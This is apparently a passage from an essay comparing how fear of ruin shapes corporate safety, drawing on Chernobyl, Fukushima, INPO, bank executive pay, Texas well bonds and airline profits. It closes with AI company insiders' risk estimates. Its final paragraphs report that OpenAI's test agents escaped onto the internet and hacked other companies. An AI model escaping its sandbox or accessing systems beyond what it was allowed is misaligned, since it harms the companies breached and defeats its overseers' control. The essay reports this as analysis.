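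An earlier accident had exposed some of the same weaknesses. In November 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad damaged its fuel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A ministry commission evidently knew better, because the following year it discussed the danger from steam and called for a faster shutdown system. The Soviet authorities did not tell the people running other RBMK plants the actual cause of the accident. They installed a faster shutdown system after 1986, with rods that took 2.5 seconds to insert.

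The operators instead had a rule that they must shut down the reactor if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was for spreading power evenly through the reactor. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had a strong reason to blame the designers. But in a 1991 report reprinted by the IAEA, Soviet investigators also found that the operating manual treated the rule this way.

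The Chernobyl test was meant to improve safety by showing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The plant should have established this before the reactor entered service in December 1983. The operators planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell almost to zero and they could only raise it back to 200. They changed the plan on the spot and went ahead. When someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods entering the core probably caused the final increase in power that destroyed the reactor.

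Soviet experts at first blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and the IAEA's advisers accepted this in 1986. By 1992 the advisers put more weight on the reactor's design, though they still considered some of the operators' actions "most ill judged".

The pressure to produce came from the state's plans for electricity, not from shareholders seeking profit, and it affected both the design and the running of the plants. The Soviet investigators traced the dangerous effect of steam to a wish to get more energy out of each load of fuel. The designers had avoided abrupt shutdowns because a region might depend on the plant for much of its power. Bonuses and penalties for plant staff favored output over safety when the two conflicted. Until 1984, the body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

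Public ownership therefore doesn't remove production pressure or the agency problem. A Soviet official who delayed a plant risked his career, just as a manager at BP might, and the harm from an accident would fall mostly on other people. The Soviet investigators concluded that nobody bore full responsibility for the safety of an operating plant. A secretive state may also suppress warnings more thoroughly than Babcock & Wilcox did, whose engineers at least sent their memos to colleagues who could have acted on them.

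### TEPCO's forecast of the Fukushima tsunami

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down.

TEPCO had built the plant in the 1960s to withstand a sea level about 3.1 meters above normal, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile. In 2002 it raised that to between 5.4 and 5.7 meters, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The same year, a government earthquake panel warned that a major tsunami could start off Fukushima. The society had no model for one because it had no data on past tsunamis from that stretch of sea, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In practice, its method treated the area as if no major tsunami could start there.

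In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated from the government panel's warning that a tsunami of up to about 15.7 meters could hit the plant, which stood only 10 meters above the sea. They told Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, in June. *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) reports that he decided to ask the engineers' society to review its guidelines and that the board never discussed the result. TEPCO (2011) lists the calculation and the referral in its own chronology, as well as a further trial calculation based on the Jogan tsunami, which hit the region in the ninth century.

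Asking outside experts to check a disputed forecast was reasonable. But the plant kept running during the review, just as the 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on its software. TEPCO took no specific measures to protect the plant during that time. On March 7, 2011, almost three years later and four days before the tsunami, company officials met a regulator for about half an hour to go through the newer estimates.

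Japan's parliament set up its own commission, which concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. A review by the International House of Japan (2026) quotes the commission's finding of a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO".

Courts have been more forgiving of the executives. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two colleagues of criminal charges, and an appeal court upheld the acquittals, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima*. The Supreme Court made them final in March 2025. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, the district court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned that award in June 2025 because it found that the tsunami had not been foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima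 disaster compensation ruling* (2025). One shareholder vowed to appeal to the Supreme Court (Arab News Japan, 2025).

A company needs much less certainty about a tsunami to justify protecting itself than a court needs to hold people personally responsible for failing to foresee one. Suppose waterproofing the plant's vital equipment would have cost 100 billion yen. With 13.3 trillion yen at stake, the work was worth paying for if it removed a risk of disaster greater than 1 in 133. If waves big enough to flood the site came on average once every 1,000 years, the chance of one in another 20 years of operation was about 1 in 50, well above that threshold.

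A seawall built to match the 2008 forecast might not have helped. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled that the state was not liable for failing to make TEPCO prepare. It reasoned that the plant would probably have flooded anyway, because the real tsunami was much larger than the forecast and came from many more directions. This is a fair point about seawalls, but it applies less to watertight doors or generators on higher ground.

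### The plant that stood higher

The Onagawa nuclear plant, about 120 kilometers north of Fukushima Daiichi, was the closest to the earthquake. Another company, Tohoku Electric, owned it. The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014) notes that it had the same type of reactor and the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi. The table's figures come from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) and from NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan’s Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say*.

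| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the site above the sea | 14.7 m | 10 m |
| Height of the tsunami | 14.3 m | 13.1 m |
| Result | No nuclear accident | Three meltdowns |

Both companies chose these heights before building. Tohoku Electric's first surveys suggested that tsunamis in the area had averaged about 3 meters, but it put the plant almost five times as high. Yanosuke Hirai, its vice president from 1960 to 1975, was known for his strictness about safety. TEPCO started with a 35-meter bluff and cut it to 10 meters, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater for cooling.

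The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* attributes the difference to the two companies' safety cultures. The comparison is good because both firms wanted to make money and avoid ruin under the same laws, so fear of ruin can't explain why one built high and the other low. But it covers only one pair of plants. By the *Bulletin*'s figures, Onagawa escaped by 40 centimeters, and a slightly bigger wave might have made Tohoku Electric look careless too. Onagawa's coast also had a longer record of destructive tsunamis, so Hirai had more reason to worry than TEPCO's planners did.

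### Unlimited liability and a company that couldn't pay

If liability caps make companies careless, unlimited liability should have made TEPCO very careful. Since 1961, Japanese law had required nuclear operators to pay for all the damage they caused, even when they were not at fault. The main exception was for exceptionally severe natural disasters, and TEPCO did not receive that exemption.

Shavell's judgment-proof problem explains part of the puzzle. The law put no limit on TEPCO's liability, but the company could lose only what it owned. Its net assets before the accident were about 2.5 trillion yen, less than a fifth of the sum in the shareholders' case. A company with that much to lose would spend 100 billion yen on waterproofing only if the risk it removed were greater than 1 in 25. If the risk were 1 in 50, the company would decline, even though the waterproofing would still be well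 worth buying for Japan as a whole.

Even then, the government kept TEPCO in business so that it could compensate victims and clean up, and took majority control in 2012. Shareholders lost most of their money but kept some of their stake.

Making executives pay reaches the same limit sooner, because no director owns anything close to 13.3 trillion yen. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely and extremely damaging.

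Limited assets don't fully explain the failure to take precautions, because cheaper ones would have paid for themselves. If TEPCO could have protected its backup power for 10 billion yen, doing so was in its own interest as long as the risk of an accident was above 1 in 250. Nothing in the public record suggests that Muto compared such figures. He doubted the forecast and asked for more study, so misjudging the odds probably mattered more than the cost.

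The United States took the opposite approach. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry has to pay for an accident. If caps were the main cause of carelessness, US plants should have had the worse record since 1979, but the meltdowns happened in Japan. Comparing two countries can't settle the question, since they also differ in earthquake risk, regulation and much else, but it does show that the lack of a cap is not enough to make a company careful.

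### Hostages of each other

In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The utilities were already setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. No law required it, and they paid for it themselves.

The utilities understood that the public would not distinguish between a well-run plant and a badly run one. If another reactor melted down, Congress or the regulator might close every plant, so each company's investment depended on the least competent operator. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. It was the first detailed history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities created to police themselves, and it described INPO as a surprising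 success for self-regulation.

Devanney stresses that US plants in effect insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, because after a large accident every reactor's owner has to contribute to the victims' compensation. He calls this a "suicide pact", which seems too strong for 1979, when an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. The prospect of losing a billion-dollar plant to a political backlash must have mattered much more.

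The utilities also found it easier to cooperate because they barely competed, unlike the firms in the two-firm models. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies whose prices the states controlled. A utility in Michigan lost nothing by telling one in Georgia how to prevent a stuck valve, and it gained some protection. Many US plants have since passed to companies that compete to sell power, which could make cooperation harder.

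### How the Institute gets its way

INPO collects operating data from every member plant and sends teams to inspect each one. Many of the inspectors are experienced staff on loan from other plants, so they know where to look for problems. After the inspection, INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, which it keeps confidential. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to speak openly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how strict the grading is.

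Chief executives must attend a meeting on the inspectors' plant evaluations, and those whose plants have done badly have to answer to the others, according to Claims Journal (2010). This gives them a reason to find out about problems early. The article quoted Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, who said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal units in Ohio. At Boeing, by contrast, the chief project engineer said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor.

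Insurance adds a financial penalty for falling short of INPO's standards, because insurers use those standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney thinks a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's inspections also help insurers see how careful a plant is. In Shavell's model, insurance encourages care only if insurers can observe it.

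The NRC relies on INPO to oversee the training of plant staff, but it has the legal power to close a plant, while INPO can only criticize one. The most famous example is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Peer pressure worked on most utilities, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little despite years of criticism from INPO's inspectors. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left the following year.

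### Results in numbers

US power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without a meltdown. Before then, they had one meltdown in a little over 400 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 400 per reactor-year, the chance of no meltdowns since 1979 would be about 1 in 22,000, so the risk almost certainly fell.

It is harder to say how far the risk fell, because one accident is very weak evidence for the earlier rate. If each reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown had always been 1 in 2,000, the utilities would have been unlucky to have one in 1979, and they would have had about a 14 percent chance of avoiding another since then without improving at all. By the 3/n rule, the record since 1979 is also consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 1 in 1,300 for each reactor.

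Measures of everyday performance are more informative because they don't depend on rare events. US reactors produced less than 60 percent of their possible output in 1980. Between 2007 and 2014 the typical reactor was able to produce about 91 percent, according to slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO. The two figures use slightly different measures, but that doesn't explain such a large improvement. Camacho reports that, according to a 1998 MIT model, INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

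This also helps explain why companies kept paying for INPO as the memory of Three Mile Island faded. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Preventing ten saves about $100 million, whether or not it also prevents a meltdown. Safety was profitable more often at these plants than at the Macondo well, where each extra day of care cost BP about $1 million.

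But high output doesn't prove that a plant is safe. Davis-Besse, the plant with the ignored near miss of 1977, was an INPO member the whole time that leaking acid was eating into the lid of its reactor. In 2002 workers found a hole in the lid about the size of a football, with only a thin steel lining holding back the pressure. The owner had wanted to keep the reactor running, and the NRC had let it postpone the inspection that revealed the hole.

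The gains also weren't all due to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, and utilities built up decades of experience with the same reactors. Since every US operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with similar companies that stayed out.

### What made it work, and whether it will last

Imitating INPO has not always brought the same results. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) recounts how operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl to share lessons as INPO does. TEPCO was a member but still delayed acting on its tsunami forecast. No regulator like the NRC backed the association in Japan, where the parliamentary commission found that regulators had been too close to the companies they oversaw.

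Several conditions seem to have helped in the United States:

- The companies had just seen an accident that frightened the public but left the industry standing.
- They believed that another one anywhere would hurt them all.
- They had little to lose by sharing what they knew.
- Their plants were similar enough for staff from one to judge another.
- A company that ignored its peers faced higher insurance costs and a regulator that could close its plant.

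The utilities already shared this interest in 1977, when Davis-Besse's valve stuck open, but they did not found INPO until a reactor had melted. People who now propose a similar institute for AI companies have to ask whether foresight would be enough to start one without such an accident.

The other conditions may not hold for new companies. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a US government program to build new types of reactor had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully without better understanding how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Place acknowledged that INPO had developed around large, conventional reactors. These are reasonable grounds to wait, but a small company with no operating plants also has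 less to lose from an industry-wide shutdown than a utility that owns ten. Place told Camacho that the whole industry would be at risk if some companies stayed out.

The NRC is planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and considers INPO's reviews "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own. But Peach Bottom's owner took INPO seriously only after the NRC had shut the plant, so weaker regulation could weaken INPO too. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where participants worried that the NRC was losing its independence and suggested that INPO and other industry bodies could publicly support a strong regulator.

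## Statistical comparisons across firms

Official inquiries look into companies like BP and Boeing because something went wrong there. Nobody has a reason to investigate a company that stayed safe because it feared ruin, so the inquiries can show how this fear fails to prevent disasters, but not how often it fails.

Suppose 1,000 firms do dangerous work. Fear of ruin makes 950 of them careful, and each of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every year. The other 50 are careless, and each has a 1 in 20 chance. Over ten years, about 10 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones will have a disaster. Someone who read the inquiries into all 30 would find carelessness in two-thirds of them and might conclude that fear of ruin usually fails, though it made 95 percent of the firms careful.

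A fairer test includes firms that escaped disaster and compares those that had a lot to lose with those that had less. But firms with more to lose tend to be bigger or better run, so it is hard to tell which of these made the difference. Disasters are also so rare that researchers usually have to count something more common, such as leaks or broken rules, and hope that it rises and falls with the risk of disaster.

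### What mortgage traders did with their own money

After 2008, many people believed that the bankers who turned mortgages into securities had seen the crash coming and carried on because the pay was good. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". If the bankers did know, the crisis came from bad incentives rather than bad judgment.

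Bonuses influence what traders buy for a bank, so those purchases are an unreliable guide to what the traders believe. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked instead at the homes such people bought for themselves. A trader who expected house prices to collapse had good reason to sell a vacation home, or at least not to buy one.

Cheng and colleagues took 400 names from the attendance list of the mortgage-securities industry's biggest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, senior enough to understand the securities but below the top executives. The researchers used public records to find which homes these attendees had bought and sold since 2000. They compared the attendees with 400 analysts who followed large companies outside homebuilding, many of whom worked for similar financial firms, and with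 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law.

The table shows what homeowners in each group did in 2005, close to the peak of the boom.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The people closest to the mortgage market were buying more and selling less. After adjusting for age and whether people already owned several homes, the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, a statistically significant difference. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

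Cheng and colleagues estimated that the managers also earned a lower return on their homes than the analysts did. The gap was 4.5 percentage points from 2000 to 2010, counting the cash needed to buy the homes. Managers who created and sold the securities lost more by trading homes than managers who invested in the securities, though the sellers should have known best what was in them. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than people at the firms that held up best.

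The managers' rising incomes may explain why they bought homes, but they seem to have counted on income that later stopped. Their average income when they bought a home was 37 percent higher in the boom than before it, compared with a rise of 16 percent for the analysts. Managers who expected a housing crash should also have expected their bonuses from mortgage securities to stop, and should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Their purchases were no more modest relative to income than before, and they sold many of these homes in 2007 to 2009.

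Some managers may have protected themselves in ways that don't appear in property records, for example by betting against homebuilders' shares. The managers don't seem to have shifted the risk to their mortgage lenders, since they typically borrowed about 80 percent of a home's price, as the analysts did.

A bigger limitation is that the homes reflect what people thought about house prices in general, not about subprime loans. A manager could know that a pool of mortgages was full of bad loans and still expect a house in Connecticut to hold its value. Richard Bowen found that most of the mortgages he surveyed at Citigroup failed the bank's own standards, and nothing in these results suggests that he was unusual. The results are evidence against the idea that bankers knowingly drove their firms into a crash, but not against the idea that some knowingly sold bad mortgages.

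### Chief executives with more at stake

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the rival explanation the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis". On this view, executives' pay led them to take excessive risks that benefited them but hurt long-term shareholders. If that was the main problem, banks whose chief executives owned a lot of the bank's shares should have done better in the crisis, because those executives had a lot to lose.

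In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) compared what the chief executives of 95 US banks owned at the end of 2006 with how their banks' shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. They kept the 18 banks that disappeared during that period through takeover, bankruptcy or delisting, so the sample wasn't limited to survivors.

These chief executives had a lot to lose. The median one held $35.6 million in the bank's shares and options, more than eight times a year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured this stake as the amount a chief executive would gain if the share price rose 1 percent. Banks where this amount was about 4.7 times as large (one standard deviation on their scale) had share returns 9.6 percentage points lower, after adjusting for size and a few other differences. Their return on equity was also 10.5 points lower.

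The result depends partly on the measure. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned, instead of the dollar value, the link with share returns was too weak to distinguish from chance. The safer conclusion is therefore that banks did no better when their chief executives had more at stake, rather than that they did worse. After accounting for other differences, they also found no clear connection between a bank's performance and large cash bonuses or stock options, which critics had blamed for the crisis.

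The chief executives evidently did not expect their shares to lose so much value. More than three-quarters reported no sales in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them hedging their holdings with financial contracts. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median loss was $5.1 million.

But keeping their shares doesn't prove the CEOs thought the danger was negligible. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that the risks looked profitable for shareholders beforehand and then turned out badly.

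Owning shares is also an odd test of whether people fear ruin. Because of the judgment-proof problem, a chief executive who thinks like a shareholder may want more risk than one who doesn't. That could produce the same result even if nobody misjudged the odds. We can't infer from the failure of shares to make executives careful what a real threat of personal ruin would have done.

### The money Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had already taken out

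James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman each lost more than $900 million on paper when their banks collapsed. Commentators used these losses to argue that pay could not have encouraged recklessness. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann replied in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that this argument left out the money both men had been taking out for years.

The study compares the total that the top five executives at each bank received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008 with what they owned at the start. The figures are in millions of 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

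| Five top executives at each bank | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Sales of shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Minus holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Neither bank took back any bonuses, although the record profits that had justified them were gone. Long-term shareholders lost most of their money over the same period. By these estimates, Fuld finished about $222 million ahead of where he began, and Cayne only $28 million ahead.

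At both banks, executives had to wait about five years to sell most of the shares they received as pay. Because they had been in their jobs a long time, they could sell some shares every year. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that this gave them a constant reason to care about the current share price, even if what raised it also made a later collapse more likely.

This is good evidence against the claim that the executives lost everything. It doesn't prove that they took risks because of their pay, and Bebchuk and colleagues don't claim that it does. They accept that the executives failed to foresee the collapse, and that overconfident people would have behaved the same way whatever their contracts said. The study covers only two banks, both famous for failing, and executives at banks that survived may have cashed out just as much.

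The total is also weak evidence about any single decision. By 2006 the money Cayne had taken out was safe whatever he did next, but he could still lose a stake worth $963 million at its peak. Having a few hundred million dollars elsewhere makes such a loss less frightening, but most people would still try to avoid it.

### Do beliefs and incentives conflict?

The two explanations conflict only in their extreme forms. The home purchases suggest that the staff did not know a crash was coming, and the chief executives' losses show that they had something at stake, but neither result shows that pay was harmless.

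Pay can also affect what people believe. A trader who gets a bonus for every mortgage deal, and whose colleagues all say that house prices never fall nationwide, has some reason to avoid evidence against that claim. After a few years the trader may sincerely believe it and buy a beach house. The purchase would reveal an honest belief that the bonus helped to create. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a belief shaped by pay from an innocent mistake. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the pay of some traders but not others and see whose beliefs changed.

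The disagreement matters more for how to prevent another crisis. In an earlier draft of their study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) warned that new pay contracts alone, such as ones that make bankers hold their shares for longer, might not be enough. Bebchuk and colleagues thought that regulators should remove bad incentives even if mistakes had caused this crisis, because those incentives might cause the next one. Both can be right, because a bonus that the bank can take back five years later won't restrain a manager who sees no danger, but it does give the manager a reason to check.

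### Texas oil producers who had to post bonds

Comparing banks is difficult because nobody assigned their chief executives large or small stakes. Texas provides a much better test because the state changed how much thousands of oil and gas producers stood to lose.

An operator is supposed to plug a well when it stops producing, so it doesn't leak into groundwater. A small company can go bankrupt instead and leave the state with an "orphan" well. A 2001 law made every operator buy a bond or similar insurance to cover the costs of such wells. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price according to a company's finances and safety record. A careless company with no money would therefore have to pay a lot.

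Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study what happened next. The rule applied to each company from its next annual license renewal. The state had assigned the renewal dates, so companies couldn't choose when to come under the rule, and those that renewed early were otherwise much like those that renewed late.

Many small companies left the business. The table, from the study's online appendix, shows the percentage of established producers that left each year.

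| Size of company | Year before the rule | First year of the rule | Year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Companies in the smallest fifth each earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas. Boomhower estimated that the rule raised the overall exit rate from about 10 percent to about 15 percent.

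After the rule, small companies that went out of business abandoned about 3 wells for every 100 leases (tracts they had the right to drill), down from about 9. Across the state, newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of the state's rules fell by roughly 23 percent. Small drillers broke the water-protection rules less often, while there was hardly any change among large drillers, who could already pay for their damage.

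Part of this improvement came from companies taking more care, and part came from the worst ones closing and bigger companies with better records taking over their production. The law frightened some careless owners into behaving well and made it too expensive for others to stay in business.

The evidence on abandoned wells is weaker than the evidence on companies leaving, because it mostly compares the years before the rule with the years after. Oil prices rose strongly after the rule, which gave owners another reason to keep their wells. The large companies are a partly useful comparison, but they had orphaned so few wells that their record could hardly improve.

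Some of the companies that left may also have been careful. In a 2003 summary by the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of relaxing the rule said that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price after September 11, 2001. Insurers have to spend money checking each company, and for a very small one that cost alone could make a bond unaffordable.

A bond also has to be large enough to get a company to plug its wells. *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death*, from ProPublica, describes how aging wells pass to smaller and smaller companies, many of which let them fall into disrepair. State bonds are often so small that a company would rather lose them than plug its wells. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), an operator on US federal land could still cover all its wells in a state with a $500,000 bond in July 2026, unless officials asked for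 more. For an operator with 100 such wells, that is $5,000 per well.

Abandoning a well differs from a blowout or a bank collapse because the owner has little to misjudge. Every owner knows that the well will eventually run dry and that plugging it will cost money. The Texas case is therefore strong evidence that companies respond to having more to lose when they can foresee the loss.

### Nuclear plants with new owners

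From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of the reactors in the United States to companies that competed to sell electricity. Critics expected the new owners to skimp on safety. A utility could usually pass the cost of safety work on to its customers, while a competitive company had to pay for it out of profits. But it also lost more when a reactor broke down, because it had no power to sell.

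The economist Catherine Hausman tested the critics' fear in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in safety at reactors that got new owners with changes over the same years at reactors that didn't. This removes the effects of industry-wide changes, such as a new federal rule or pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Her safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation doses.

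Safety did not get worse at the plants that changed hands, and on some measures it may have improved. The most likely reason is that what made the plants safer mostly made them more profitable too, because a faulty pump that could contribute to an accident is much more likely to cause a costly shutdown first.

The new owners were not a random selection of companies, however. Several already ran other reactors, so the plants may have improved because of that experience and not because the owners had more to lose. More seriously, no reactor in either group melted down, so Hausman's results provide little direct evidence about the risk that people fear most. Fifty reactors running for ten years make 500 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule, having no meltdowns in that time is consistent with a terrible meltdown rate, up to 1 in 170 a year for each reactor.

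### Airline profits and accidents

Another economist, Nancy Rose, asked in 1990 whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. Using records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, she compared each airline's profit margin with its safety record in the following year. She used the following year's record because a crash can itself wipe out profits.

Less profitable airlines had more accidents and more minor incidents, and the pattern was clearest among the smaller airlines. We would expect this if fear of ruin makes firms careful, because a failing airline has less future income to protect than a profitable one. Ohlrogge's finding that companies pollute more as they approach bankruptcy is consistent with this explanation.

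But a profitable airline also has more money to spend on maintenance and training. A struggling airline might want to be just as careful but be unable to afford it, or bad management could cause both the losses and the accidents. Rose's comparison can't fully separate these explanations. If lack of money is the reason, a loan or a strict inspector would do more for a poor airline's safety than a greater fear of crashing.

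Profit is no guarantee either, since Boeing had money to spare when it developed the 737 MAX.

### When having more to lose brought more care

Texas oil producers took more care when they had more to lose, and US airlines and nuclear plants probably did too. Banks whose chief executives had more to lose did not do better. One possible reason for the difference is that some failures are common and easy to measure. Small Texas companies were orphaning wells every month, so an insurer could learn which kinds of company did this and charge them more. Reactors break down often enough for owners to learn what a breakdown costs, but hardly anyone running a bank in 2006 had lived through a nationwide fall in house prices.

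Banks also had frequent measurements, which is a problem for this explanation. They counted their trading losses every day, and years of small losses made them more confident. BP counted injuries, which were also common, and learned nothing about blowouts from them. Frequent failures seem to help only if they have the same causes as the rare disaster. Unplanned reactor shutdowns come closer to this than slips and falls on an oil rig.

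Even at a nuclear reactor, profit and safety can conflict. An owner who loses money whenever the plant stops has good reason to fix anything that might stop it, but also to put off an inspection that requires a shutdown. Davis-Besse's owner postponed such an inspection while acid was eating into the reactor's lid.

Who does the checking may also matter. Insurers in Texas had their own money at risk, which gave them a reason to find out which producers were careless. AIG also had its own money at risk when it insured mortgage securities, but it charged far too little. The difference may again be experience, since AIG had never had to pay for a nationwide housing crash. Four industries are too few to be sure, and they also differ in firm size and in how strictly governments regulate them.

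Researchers can detect extra care only if failures are common enough to count, so most studies of this kind will come from industries where firms can also learn from experience. The banks are an exception, because one rare disaster hit 95 of them at the same time.

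## What AI companies have said and done about their own risks

Some leaders of AI companies have publicly estimated the chance that their technology causes a catastrophe, whereas mortgage traders in 2006 didn't tell the public what they thought would happen to house prices. Researchers had to infer the traders' views from the homes they bought. No such AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the evidence on whether fear of ruin restrains these companies comes from what insiders say and what the companies do. Resignations and delays deserve more weight than public warnings, because someone who resigns gives up a job and a delay can cost a company money, while a warning requires little sacrifice.

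### The risks that insiders describe

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as adding that this leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is much greater, compare his attitude with that of bridge engineers. A bridge should have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure in fifty years, and even the bottom of Amodei's range is 10,000 times higher. His figure is a guess, like other such figures, and he gave it before the events of 2026.

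On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month.

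Warnings like these can also be good advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, made this point in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He also expected Coxon to have another well-paid job within a week. Karpf accepts that the insiders mean what they say, but he doesn't think their sincerity is a reason to believe them. In his view, the people who worry about AI safety belong to a closed community that has talked itself into extreme conclusions.

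Whether Karpf is right about the danger matters a lot for policy but less for judging the survival argument, because a developer's fear of ruin depends on what they believe. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction should be careful even if the true chance is zero. If Karpf is right that the insiders are sincere, their companies' conduct is a fair test of whether such fear makes developers careful.

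Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. In the leaked document, Anthropic said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't sue them later, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. An investor could also believe the warning and still buy the shares, because the same prospectus laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion. If there were a 10 percent chance of losing all of a $2 trillion value, the average outcome would still be $1.8 trillion.

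### Signs of restraint

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

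LeCun's see-and-stop view predicts this kind of response, but a company whose agents have just broken into other firms' computers also has ordinary reasons to stop, such as finding the fault and limiting its legal liability. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the breach. Altman's own account is also our only evidence of why the company paused.

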